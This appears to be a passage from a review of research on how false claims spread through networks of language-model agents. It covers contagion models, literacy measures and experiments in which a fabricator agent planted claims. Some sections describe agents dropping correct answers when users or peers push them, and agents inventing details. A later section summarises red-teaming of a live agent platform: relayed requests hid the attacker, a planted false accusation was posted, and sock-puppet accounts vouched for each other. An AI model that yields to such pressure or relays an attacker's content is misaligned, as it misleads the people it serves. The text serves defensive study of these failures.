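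With a small attachment to the initial belief (g = 0.1) and everything else the same, the others' belief levels off at 47%. If an agent counts as contaminated when its belief is above 50%, the reach falls from 100% at g = 0 to zero. Small errors in measuring g can therefore greatly change this model's forecasts of reach.

The model fits some real conversations well. Abedini and colleagues had groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent defending a wrong answer, and recorded the probability each agent gave to every option. Across six language models and two sets of questions, the fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in those probabilities. When they fitted the equations only through the seventh round, the equations explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

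This support is weaker than it seems because beliefs usually settled within ten rounds, which made the last three relatively easy to predict. The agents' instructions also set how readily they should change their minds, following the same theory that the researchers were testing.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested averaging more directly and found that it often fails. Each of eight small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, was given a conversation in which it had already stated its confidence in a claim. It was then shown a peer's confidence and gave a new figure. An average must lie between the two original figures, but 22% to 68% of the new figures, depending on the model, fell outside them. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a peer. Counting only the changes that went against this drift, the share was 4% to 38%. When the model and its peer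 disagreed substantially, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer, which no weighted average can do.

These small departures can add up. In groups of 12 real agents discussing false claims, the final average confidence was 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B. Averaging would have kept each group near its starting point. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that agents usually reached agreement, but the position they agreed on depended little on where they started and seemed to depend more on the topic and the model's biases.

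Dhayalkar also found that stubborn agents had much less influence than an averaging model predicts. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured updates, permanently committing 10% of them to the true answer changed the final average by at most 0.15. If agents had simply moved halfway towards a random neighbour in each of the 30 rounds, the committed agents would have closed almost four-fifths of the gap to the true answer. Instead, they mostly prevented the others from agreeing. Abedini and colleagues' results may differ because their stubborn agent wrote arguments to a handful of others, while Dhayalkar's only stated a number.

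The claim in Dhayalkar's title is too broad. Connectivity explained almost none of the differences in the final average, but every agent heard from only one neighbour per round, however many it had. More links therefore could not bring more exposures, which is the main way connections raise the risk in SEICS. The agents also started with a range of beliefs, so no claim had to spread across the network from a single agent. The result shows that topology matters little when agents receive a fixed number of messages and the outcome is a group average.

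### Popularity, awareness and contacts

The models so far track agents. *Linear inelastic kinetic equations modelling the spread of fake news* (Fraia, Loy and Tosin, 2025) instead tracks the popularity of a news item among people. It uses a kinetic model, a type physicists developed for gases, which describes a population through the combined effect of many small encounters.

Each person has an *awareness*, or ability to recognise fake news, between 0 and 1, and each item has a reliability on the same scale. When a person encounters an item, their awareness moves towards 1 if the population's average awareness is higher than the item's reliability, and towards 0 otherwise. Fraia and colleagues take the simplest case, in which each encounter moves a person's awareness all the way to 0 or 1, so the population ends up divided into fully aware and fully unaware people.

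An item loses a fixed fraction of its popularity at every encounter. If the person reposts it, it also gains popularity in proportion to that person's number of contacts. Unaware people repost everything, while aware people repost only what is reliable enough for them. The average popularity of an unreliable item eventually settles at

(gain per contact ÷ rate of decay) × average number of contacts × share of unaware people

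The formula for a reliable item omits the last factor. In one of the paper's examples, about 21% of people end up aware, so unreliable news would settle at 79% of the popularity of reliable news.

In this formula, the effects of literacy and connections multiply. Doubling everyone's contacts doubles an item's popularity, and making half the people aware halves the popularity of unreliable items, however many contacts people have. This holds only because the model assumes that awareness and contacts are unrelated. Suppose half the population has two contacts, the other half has ten, and half the population is aware. If awareness and contacts are unrelated, each encounter with an unreliable item leads to reposts that reach three contacts on average. The average is five if the well-connected people are the unaware ones, and one if they are the aware ones. A study of AI agents would therefore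 need to measure both properties in the same agents.

The model has no tipping point like R = 1. People keep encountering the item at a constant rate however few have shared it, so it never dies out unless everyone is aware. The model therefore suits a claim that agents find by searching, on a popular page, better than one they pass directly to each other. Evidence for the model would be a steady level of reposts in proportion to average contacts, even for items that start with very few shares. The model assumes that the network never changes and that people finish learning before the item spreads. Agents would need lasting memory or further training to learn from experience.

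### When models train on contaminated text

A false claim can also outlast every conversation by entering the text that developers use to train the next model. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop with two quantities, the average distortion of people's beliefs and the distortion of AI output. Distortion means the distance between a set of beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and the truth. In each period:

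- new social distortion = m × social distortion + b × AI distortion
- new AI distortion = h × AI distortion + (1 − h) × social distortion

Here m is the share of social distortion that survives checking and circulates again, b is the amount that AI output adds, and h is the weight of older data in training.

Suppose people get half their information from AI, checking or forgetting removes 20% of all distortion each period, and resharing among people multiplies distortion by 1.6. Then m is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.64, and b is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If AI distortion stayed constant, social distortion would settle at a fixed level because m is below 1. With retraining, stability requires m + b to be below 1. Here the sum is 1.04, so distortion grows. Filtering out slightly more than 10% of the distortion in AI output would stop the growth.

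Because the retraining weight h does not appear in this condition, retraining more often on new text changes how fast distortion grows or shrinks, but not which it does. The sum m + b can exceed 1 only if resharing among people amplifies distortion faster than checking removes it, as it does in the example (1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28). Without that amplification, the loop is stable in this model, however much people rely on AI.

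Bos and Bosi's equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can predict when distortion starts to grow but not how large it gets. They also combine all false claims into one average. To look for this loop, a researcher could question a new model version with an empty memory and no web access. If it gives a false answer that the previous version didn't, and the claim had become common in text collected between the two versions, training is a likely route. None of the other models of the spread could explain that answer, because the agent wasn't exposed to the claim during the experiment.

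### Experiments that separate the models

In a single experiment, researchers usually choose between independent exposures with correction (as in SEICS), a threshold set as a share of neighbours, and averaging. These models predict different effects for four changes a researcher can make to a network.

| Change | Independent exposures | Share threshold | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neighbours send the claim once each, instead of one sending it three times | Same risk | Higher risk | Nearly the same change in belief |
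| Add clean neighbours that state the true answer | No effect | Lower risk while the claim is rare | Slower change in belief |
| Make the network more clustered, with the same number of links | Less spread, because more messages go to agents that already hold the claim | Sometimes more spread | Slower change in belief |
| Remove the seed after several rounds | The claim survives only if R is above 1 | The claim survives only if enough agents already hold it | Belief stays where it is, or returns towards its initial level if agents are attached to it |

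Banerjee and Moghaddas tested two of these changes, and both results favour a threshold. In simulated networks of 30 agents with the same average degree, the claim reached an average of 67% of agents when the network was highly clustered and 43% when the links were nearly random. In another test, they added agents that never gave up the claim, then gradually removed them. It took many of these agents to establish the claim, but once every agent held it, the others kept it after the added agents were gone. If each exposure acted independently, the outcome would not depend on this history.

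They also found that identical starting conditions could lead to either wide or very limited spread. This is weaker evidence for a threshold, because a simple contagion with correction can also die out by chance in one run and spread widely in another. Because the agents saw a count of endorsing peers instead of actual messages, the experiments can't show whether agents would keep such a count themselves during a conversation.

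Agents may not follow any of the three rules exactly. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible rule that physicists developed for magnets. The agent's own leaning and each neighbour's opinion add to or subtract from a total, which a logistic (S-shaped) curve converts into the probability that the agent holds a view. The probability changes gradually if each neighbour has a small effect, but if the effect is large, the curve is so steep that it resembles a threshold. Unlike in SEICS, clean neighbours count against the claim.

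El and colleagues fitted this rule to around 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. For four language models, it predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A version that ignored connections and used only the whole group's average opinion scored 54% to 74%. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers labelled some links as friendly and others as unfriendly. But it also suggests that connections can help predict which agents will hold a view, even where they are little help in predicting the group's average.

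On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced their neighbours more than agents with a wrong answer did. A model that gives every message the same weight would therefore overestimate how far a false claim spreads among agents that can recognise a better argument.

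## Measuring an agent's literacy

The number of false claims an agent accepts isn't enough to tell whether it recognises falsehoods or rejects everything. Suppose a researcher shows two agents the same set of true and false claims. The first accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, while the second accepts 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. The second agent accepts one-sixth as many false claims, but it also rejects 40% of the true ones, so it may be reluctant to believe anything rather than good at spotting falsehoods.

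### Separating literacy from scepticism

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, provides a separate measure of each of these two qualities. It assumes that each claim seems more or less credible to the agent. The perceived credibility of true claims follows a bell curve, and that of false claims follows another with the same width and a lower centre. The curves overlap because some false claims look credible and some true ones look doubtful. The agent accepts every claim whose perceived credibility is above a cutoff, called the *criterion*.

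Literacy is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Scepticism is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves:

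c = −½ × [z(share of true claims accepted) + z(share of false claims accepted)]

A positive c means the agent is reluctant to accept claims, and a negative c means it accepts them readily.

| Agent | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% (z = 1.28) | 30% (z = −0.52) | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Cautious | 60% (z = 0.25) | 5% (z = −1.64) | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The agents are almost equally literate. Given one true claim and one false claim, an agent with a d′ of 1.8 would rate the true one as more credible about 90% of the time, compared with 91% for a d′ of 1.9 and 50% for a d′ of 0. If the trusting agent kept its literacy but became as reluctant to accept claims as the cautious one, it would accept 58% of true claims and 5.5% of false ones. Nearly all of the difference in contamination therefore comes from scepticism.

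If an agent meets each false claim once, the share it accepts is its adoption probability q. Greater literacy or greater scepticism can lower q, but literacy has to improve a great deal to match a modest increase in scepticism. The trusting agent would need a literacy (d′) of about 4 to lower its q from 30% to 5% with no change in its scepticism (c).

Sceptical agents can also reject corrections, which are true claims, and a count of contaminated agents doesn't show this drawback. Suppose agents respond to corrections at a rate proportional to the share of true claims they accept. Replacing trusting agents with cautious ones would divide q by six, but each contaminated agent would then spread the claim for 1.5 times as long. In the SEICS model, the reproduction number R would therefore fall by a factor of four instead of six.

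Detecting small differences in d′ requires very large tests. With 100 true and 100 false claims, the standard error of d′ is about 0.22 for the trusting agent and 0.25 for the cautious one, each more than twice the 0.09 difference between the two agents' d′ values. A researcher would need roughly 10,000 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The theory also assumes that making an agent more or less willing to accept claims moves its criterion without changing d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that this held approximately for language models that judged texts. The criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model. For example, when one version of Gemma 3 4B was told how common each class of text was, its judgments shifted about twice as far under one wording as under another. A literacy test should therefore give the agent the same instructions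 it has in the network.

### Giving in to right and wrong challenges

The most direct use of d′ on language models tests how they respond when someone disagrees with them. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) first found questions that each of seven models answered consistently. A simulated user then pushed the model away from its answer, towards a wrong answer if the model was right and towards the right answer if it was wrong, using the same wording in both cases. Giving in counted like accepting a true claim if the user was right, and like accepting a false claim if the user was wrong.

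| Model | Gave in to a user who was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover several kinds of pressure, such as plain disagreement, repetition and claims of authority. When the user was right, every model except the two GPT-6 models changed its answer at least 79% of the time. Llama accepted false corrections just as readily as valid ones, so a test with only valid corrections would have rated it too highly.

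Llama also shows a limit of the method. If an agent accepts all the claims of one kind, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the number accepted and one to the total. The result then depends on the number of claims in the test. Accepting 20 true claims out of 20 gives a z of about 2.0, while accepting 200 out of 200 gives 2.8. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem when it tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had received. All the models recognised their own pairs almost perfectly, so differences in d′ reflected only their errors on the pairs they had received. A better test uses claims hard enough to keep both acceptance rates away from 0% and 100%.

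Citing a source did more damage than forceful language. When the user named a textbook without reporting what it said, five of the seven models became more inclined to give in, and d′ fell in four. Those four became worse at telling whether the user was right even though the citation offered a clue, since the textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. More strongly worded challenges made little difference to most models, and the GPT-6 models gave in to them less often.

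Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. When the pressure was a claim of authority, this instruction cut how often Llama gave in to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted a valid correction from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answers under every kind of pressure without becoming more literate. A researcher who measured only the false answers would have concluded that the instruction improved both models' judgment.

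### Giving in to peers

In a network, the pressure comes from other agents. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers agreed on a wrong one, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one. The last column below shows d′, calculated from each model's rates.

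| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right | Right answers abandoned when peers were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | −0.6 |

Gemma had the lowest d′ of the four because it hardly ever accepted a correction. It also abandoned the fewest right answers, so a study that measured only contamination would rank it as the most literate.

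The negative scores don't mean that these models prefer falsehoods. Models usually get questions wrong because the questions are hard, and Qu and colleagues point out that bare answers from peers may not help with hard ones. Basta and colleagues also used separate sets of easy and hard questions, so their scores have the same weakness. A cleaner design would measure both rates on the same questions. Peers would endorse the true answer in one conversation and a false answer in another, and the agent would have no earlier answer to defend.

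Asking a model to think harder doesn't reliably help. In the same experiments, models that reasoned step by step abandoned fewer right answers, but only when all the peers were wrong. Asking models to reflect on the whole conversation made them less willing to change any answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that step-by-step reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

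### The adoption curve

These experiments compared a few fixed levels of peer pressure. Banerjee and Moghaddas instead increased the number of endorsing peers one at a time. They gave a model a forecast, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and asked it to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

They didn't count answers over many runs. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next fragment of text a score, or *logit*. Banerjee and Moghaddas read the scores for the opening fragments of ADOPT and DECLINE and converted them into a probability:

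probability of adopting = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for ADOPT − score for DECLINE))

Equal scores give 50%. If ADOPT leads by 2, the probability is 88%, and if it trails by 2, the probability is 12%.

Repeating this for zero to ten endorsing peers produces the *adoption curve*. The curve is S-shaped, so the first and last endorsements have little effect and those in the middle have a large one. The adoption threshold is the number of peers at which the curve crosses 50%. For instance, if the probability of adoption is 40% with three peers and 60% with four, the threshold is 3.5. If each endorsement were an independent exposure, the first would add the most.

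The S shape alone is weak evidence of a special response to groups. The conversion formula is itself S-shaped, so the curve would be an S even if each added peer increased the score difference by the same amount. The curve's steepness also depends on how extreme a model's scores are in general. *Represented but misread* found more extreme scores in models given further training after learning to predict text than in the original versions, so a steep curve doesn't necessarily mean that a model is very sensitive to peers. Thresholds are easier to compare because they depend only on where the two scores are equal.

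Plausibility had a large effect on the threshold. Besides temperatures, Banerjee and Moghaddas tested forecasts of the next morning's drive into Boston:

| Model and forecast | Plausible | Borderline | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, temperature (22, 35 or 45°C) | 2.1 peers | 5.2 peers | 9.9 peers |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute (35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours) | 3.3 peers | 3.6 peers | 7.1 peers |

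The source mattered as well. Qwen accepted a plausible temperature once three professional meteorologists endorsed it, but needed 9.4 endorsements from people known for spreading rumours. Mistral almost always rejected claims endorsed by rumour-spreaders, however many there were.

Instructions about the agent's character could override both influences. Qwen agents with "hardened" or "skeptical" instructions never accepted a forecast, while credulous ones accepted both plausible and implausible forecasts from one peer. Only agents with "trusting" instructions treated the two kinds differently. The hardened agents are the clearest case of safety without literacy, since no number of endorsements could persuade them. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite a similar finding by Lin and colleagues (2026) that agents' assigned characters change how well a whole community resists planted misinformation.

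The researchers measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three levels each of plausibility, source and character, to see whether these factors act separately. A single underlying dimension accounted for 98% of the variation in Qwen's temperature thresholds and 96% in Mistral's. The researchers interpret this dimension as *coherence*, or how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. As evidence, they found that telling an agent that Boston was having a heat wave raised its threshold for accepting 22°C.

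A simpler model, in which each factor adds a fixed number of peers to the threshold or subtracts one regardless of the other two factors, accounts for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. Some of this regularity may come from extreme characters. An agent that never accepts anything has a threshold of 11 for every claim, and a credulous agent has a very low threshold for every claim, so the thresholds for different claims rise and fall together.

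A claim's coherence doesn't establish its truth. Mistral's thresholds imply that with five endorsing peers, it would accept a forecast of 22°C even if the forecast were false, and reject one of 45°C even if that forecast were correct. The forecasts were for an unspecified tomorrow, so none of them was true or false, and d′ can't be calculated from the curve. The curve also comes from only two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The standard instructions told each agent that it tends to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, so the prompt partly created the threshold the experiment measured.

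### 540 false claims and ten models

Yu and colleagues tested larger models on 540 claims that were definitely false. Each claim placed something invented in a real or invented group, for example a new member named Sohwa in the pop group IVE. The claims covered eight domains, from commerce to mathematics. The researchers checked that web records contained no match, then removed claims that a small Qwen model accepted without evidence.

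Each trial had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five could judge it freely. The fabricator first wrote a message and an article, and the group then searched, messaged and published for ten rounds, as described earlier. In the main experiment, all six agents used the same model. As a baseline, each model judged every claim once with no messages, memory or search results.

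| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |

The last column averages three network layouts. Across the separate layouts, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%.

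Testing the models alone poorly predicted how many claims they would accept after interacting in the group. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the most claims alone, but fewer than any Qwen model after interaction. Qwen3-32B accepted none alone and the most after interaction. The selection of claims explains some of this, because removing those that a Qwen model accepted would lower the baseline most for related models. But it can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-14B, which both accepted 0.2% of claims alone, were 55 percentage points apart after interaction.

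Larger models were not consistently better at resisting misinformation. Acceptance of false claims rose with size across the three smallest Qwen models and barely differed between the two Llama models. Yu and colleagues suggest that broader knowledge may give a model more ways to reconcile a false claim with that knowledge. Another possible reason is that the fabricator used the same model as its targets, so larger targets were paired with a more capable persuader.

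An additional experiment helps separate how easily a model is persuaded from how well it persuades others. It used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator for every group, on a sample of 100 claims, with all agents linked to one another. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 10.0% of the claims, compared with 47.2% in the same layout when Opus was also the fabricator. GPT-5.5 accepted 30.6%, down from 52.3% with its own model as the fabricator. But Llama-3.1-8B accepted more claims from the Qwen fabricator, 81.2% instead of 64.7%. The acceptance rates in the main table therefore reflect both effects. Even with the same fabricator, larger size didn't protect the Qwen models, since Qwen3-32B accepted 93.6% of the claims and Qwen3-14B accepted 92.2%.

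### Plausible claims and impossible ones

Yu and colleagues divided the claims into four levels of plausibility. The table averages the four Qwen models.

| Level | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible, such as a band adding a member | 2.4% | 97.8% |
| Unusual but feasible | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| Implausible but consistent with itself | 0.4% | 83.9% |
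| Impossible by logic, physical law or a fixed rule | 0.0% | 82.4% |

Subject matter had a larger effect than plausibility. After interaction, the Qwen models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of those about mathematics.

The first and last rows need different interpretations. An agent that accepts a highly plausible claim, such as a product launch, may be doing the best it can with the evidence. A real launch would also reach it as an unfamiliar name in an article, and the simulated web offered no independent way to check the claim. But an agent can reject an impossible claim, such as one about the largest prime number, without looking anything up. The Qwen models accepted none of the impossible claims when asked alone, so their later acceptance is much stronger evidence of a failure of literacy.

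In one trial with GPT-5.5, an agent rightly doubted a false claim that Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan, then accepted it a round later. In the first round, the agent found the fabricator's article and two real pages about other Xiaomi bands. It answered that it was uncertain, because the real pages didn't confirm the product and the evidence was not independent enough. In the next round, a neighbour told the agent that it accepted the claim, and the agent's search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by agents that had accepted the claim. The agent then accepted the claim and wrote its own article. It had noticed that a single article was not independent confirmation, but then accepted several articles that traced back to the same fabricator.

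Published articles were more persuasive than conversation. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B agents only web search, acceptance was 85.0%, compared with 27.5% with conversation alone and 6.6% with memory alone. A test that shows an agent only its peers' opinions could therefore miss most of the agent's vulnerability.

False beliefs also affected later work. After the interaction, the researchers asked agents to recommend three items from the group the claim was about. The invented item appeared in 15% of answers from Claude Opus 5 and 76% of those from Qwen3-32B. But an agent's answers don't always predict its actions. In a separate experiment by Basta and colleagues, agents handled customer accounts and were allowed to change an email address only after a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule under pressure, including Llama, which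 gave in to almost every wrong challenge about its answers. These agents could check for the confirmation message, while agents asked for recommendations had nothing similar to check.

The results of Yu and colleagues cannot provide a d′ because every claim was false, so an agent that rejected all unfamiliar statements would have scored perfectly. The experiments of Huang and colleagues described earlier have the same limitation, since the advocates always argued for a false answer. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) comes closer to measuring d′ because it tracked which agents adopted true testimony and which adopted false testimony about the same event. It found that groups that pooled their evidence well when everyone was honest did not stay reliable once one key agent lied.

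### Agents compared with people

Evidence on whether agents are more easily influenced than people comes mainly from choices that have no true answer. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) repeated two experiments previously run with people. Participants chose between energy policies or messaging apps with different features, and saw what share of their peers had chosen each one. Five language models made similar choices while playing the original participants, with the same age, education and other characteristics.

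The researchers estimated how much each participant valued the options' features and their popularity, then calculated an adoption threshold:

threshold = (value of keeping things as they are − value of the option's features) / weight given to popularity

If keeping the current app is worth 2, the new app's features are worth 1 and the weight on popularity is 4, the participant switches when a quarter of their friends have switched. Halving the weight to 2 raises the threshold to half of their friends.

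All five models had lower average thresholds than people in both experiments. In the policy experiment, popularity made up 13% of the total importance people gave to features, compared with 24% for DeepSeek, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 51% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini was an exception at 12%, although each additional supporter still had a larger effect on it than on people.

Feng and colleagues then simulated adoption in 18 real networks of school friendships, starting with 1% of members. Replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied support for a policy by 1.14 and adoption of an app by 2.22. They call this the amplifier effect. It suggests that agents could help a false claim spread to people as well as to each other, but the experiments didn't test this. Agents' lower thresholds for adopting a messaging app don't show that they are less literate than people, because an app becomes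 more useful as more friends use it, whereas a false claim doesn't become truer as more agents accept it.

Agents can judge real headlines more accurately than people. In *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*, Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B play eight characters and judge 2,132 true and misleading headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer. Human judges were right about 63% of the time. Six of the eight GPT-4 characters and five of the eight Llama characters did better. A character's outlook mattered more than its profession, and characters who believed in conspiracies or were prone to misinformation labelled more of the misleading headlines as true.

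Accuracy reflects both literacy and scepticism, so these scores don't establish which of the two an outlook changes. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of true claims in the test. If half the claims are true, the trusting agent described at the start is right 80% of the time and the cautious one 77.5%. If only one claim in ten is true, the same agents score 72% and 91.5%. Farr and colleagues' agents also judged each headline alone, and Yu and colleagues' models did well under that condition too.

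Agents that imitate people also get the causes of susceptibility wrong. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara gave language models profiles of people who had taken three surveys on misinformation, then asked the models to answer as those people. In the health survey, the correlation between believing a false claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for people and 0.93 for the models. The profiles explained 7% of the variation in people's beliefs and 83% of the variation in the models' answers. In all three surveys, the models relied heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and made almost no use of information about the person's social contacts, even though that information helped predict how people answered.

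This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that models pay more attention than people to their peers. The profiles that Choi and colleagues used described whom a person talked to, while the experiments on apps and policies stated how many peers had chosen an option. A model can respond strongly to an explicit count of endorsements and still fail to work out what someone's social contacts imply. Researchers who use simulated people to study contamination would therefore probably overestimate the role of attitudes and underestimate that of connections. All the survey claims were false, so this study can't separate literacy from scepticism either.

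### A literacy test under social pressure

A test of literacy has to include other agents, because an agent that knows the correct answer may not keep it. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studied agents that consult others before deciding on a user's behalf. A wrong consensus could override what the deciding agent knew, and accuracy fell with larger misleading groups, more capable members and longer arguments.

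The test needs equal numbers of true and false claims, paired so that both are similar in subject, plausibility and familiarity to the agent. The agent should judge every claim in a fresh conversation, first alone and then with a fixed number of peers endorsing it. Peers must endorse true and false claims equally often and with equally good arguments, or the agent could score well just by following them. The descriptions of the peers should also stay the same, because *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports evidence that models agree more often with peers whose assigned character matches their own. If the agents in the network can search, the test should supply articles for both kinds of claim.

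Keeping the number of endorsements fixed prevents an agent's connections from affecting its literacy score. The researcher can then calculate d′ and c for each level of pressure. In an invented example, two agents get identical scores when alone:

| Agent and condition | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, alone | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Agent A, with five endorsing peers | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
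| Agent B, with five endorsing peers | 92% | 50% | 1.4 | −0.7 |

Both agents accept half of the false claims under pressure, so one such encounter is equally risky for each. Agent A has mainly become more likely to accept any claim, while agent B has lost much of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. If instructions made each agent cautious enough to accept only 10% of false claims under the same pressure, agent A would still accept about 85% of true ones, while agent B would accept only 55%.

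## Measuring connections and exposure

In a literacy test, the researcher sets the number of endorsements an agent sees, but in a working network that number varies between agents and has to be recovered from logs. The researcher uses the logs to build an *exposure map*, a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first sent the second the false claim.

### From logs to a map

The researcher first identifies the links the system allows, then uses the message logs to find which links the agents used and which messages contained the claim. Next, the researcher checks pages, files and memories, because they can carry an agent's text to readers the agent never messaged.

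The following invented log comes from the earlier six-agent network of two triangles joined by the link C–D.

| Round | Logged event | Entry in the exposure map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tells B the claim | A → B, by message |
| 1 | A writes to C about something else | None |
| 2 | B publishes a page repeating the claim | None until someone reads it |
| 3 | F searches the web and reads B's page | B → F, by page |
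| 4 | F sends the claim to D and E, but E's input is full and the software drops the message | F → D, by message |
| 5 | F starts a new session and reloads its notes, which contain the claim | F → F, by memory |

In the network diagram, B and F are three links apart, and C and D would both have to pass the claim on for it to reach F along those links. Instead, F got it in one step by reading B's page. C has three neighbours, as many as D, but never received the claim. The dropped message shows why the log has to record what entered each model's input as well as what other agents sent. The log also has to record times, because an agent that read B's page before B added the claim was not exposed to it there.

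For each agent, the researcher can then count exposures, distinct senders and distinct origins, which can differ widely. In the trial with the invented Xiaomi wristband described earlier, the agent that changed its position sat at the edge of a tree, with one neighbour and no link to the fabricator. But the inputs that Yu and colleagues published show that, in the round when it accepted the claim, it had four exposures from three senders and a single origin: a message from its neighbour and one article each from that neighbour, the fabricator and a third agent.

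Hidden links can also run through objects that agents edit. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a film recommender in which 100 agents represent users and other agents represent films. After a user agent rates a film, the film's agent rewrites its description, which the next user agent reads. Two users can therefore influence each other without exchanging a message. The researchers made a quarter of the agents promote a planted concept, such as an obscure film genre, and varied the catalogue from 200 films to 50. A smaller catalogue creates more hidden links because more users share each film.

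Contamination of the film descriptions rose as the catalogue shrank, but contamination among user agents showed no consistent trend, so more hidden links don't guarantee more contaminated user agents. The test for contamination in user agents was loose. A judge model checked whether the planted concept appeared in an agent's memory, which is closer to measuring exposure than acceptance.

Tracing a claim to its origin is harder when agents reword it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one test, an agent rewrote an attacker's request before passing it on, so the recipient saw no trace of the attacker. In another, the attacker got an agent to post a false accusation against another agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of these agents invented supporting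 details, and nothing in the activity pointed back to the attacker.

The agents relayed these messages without detecting that they were serving an attacker, and none of them could see the whole route. Microsoft Research therefore recommends that platforms keep records of which agents sent what to whom. Searching those records for matching words would miss the reworded messages, so researchers need both the text of each message and the inputs that preceded it. In the same tests, some agents forwarded false alerts to the people they worked for, so an exposure map should include people. One attacker also ran three accounts that vouched for each other, which the map should show as three senders with one origin.

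### In-degree, out-degree and position

*Colosseum* (2026) tested how in-degree affects an agent's own risk, using agents that had to schedule meetings. Several agents repeatedly broadcast the same falsehood, such as that a colleague was away all week. In most of the six network types, belief in the falsehood rose roughly linearly with the number of agents repeating it. The group's overall scheduling result changed less, so the number of exposures predicted belief better than harm.

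For independent exposures, the useful figure is the number of contaminated senders at each moment, which a diagram of permitted links can't provide.

Out-degree affects how much harm an agent can do after it accepts the claim. If one exposure contaminates a recipient 40% of the time, an agent that sends the claim once to each of ten recipients contaminates four on average, compared with 0.8 for an agent with two recipients. But the recipients' other connections matter too. Suppose six agents follow the averaging model of Abedini and colleagues, and one of them is certain of a false claim and never updates. The other five start with a belief of 0, and each settles halfway between 0 and the average belief of its neighbours.

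| Position of the agent that never updates | Agents it sends to | Average final belief of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 50% |
| Any position, with all agents linked | 5 | 17% |
| Outer agent of a star | 1 | 7.5% |

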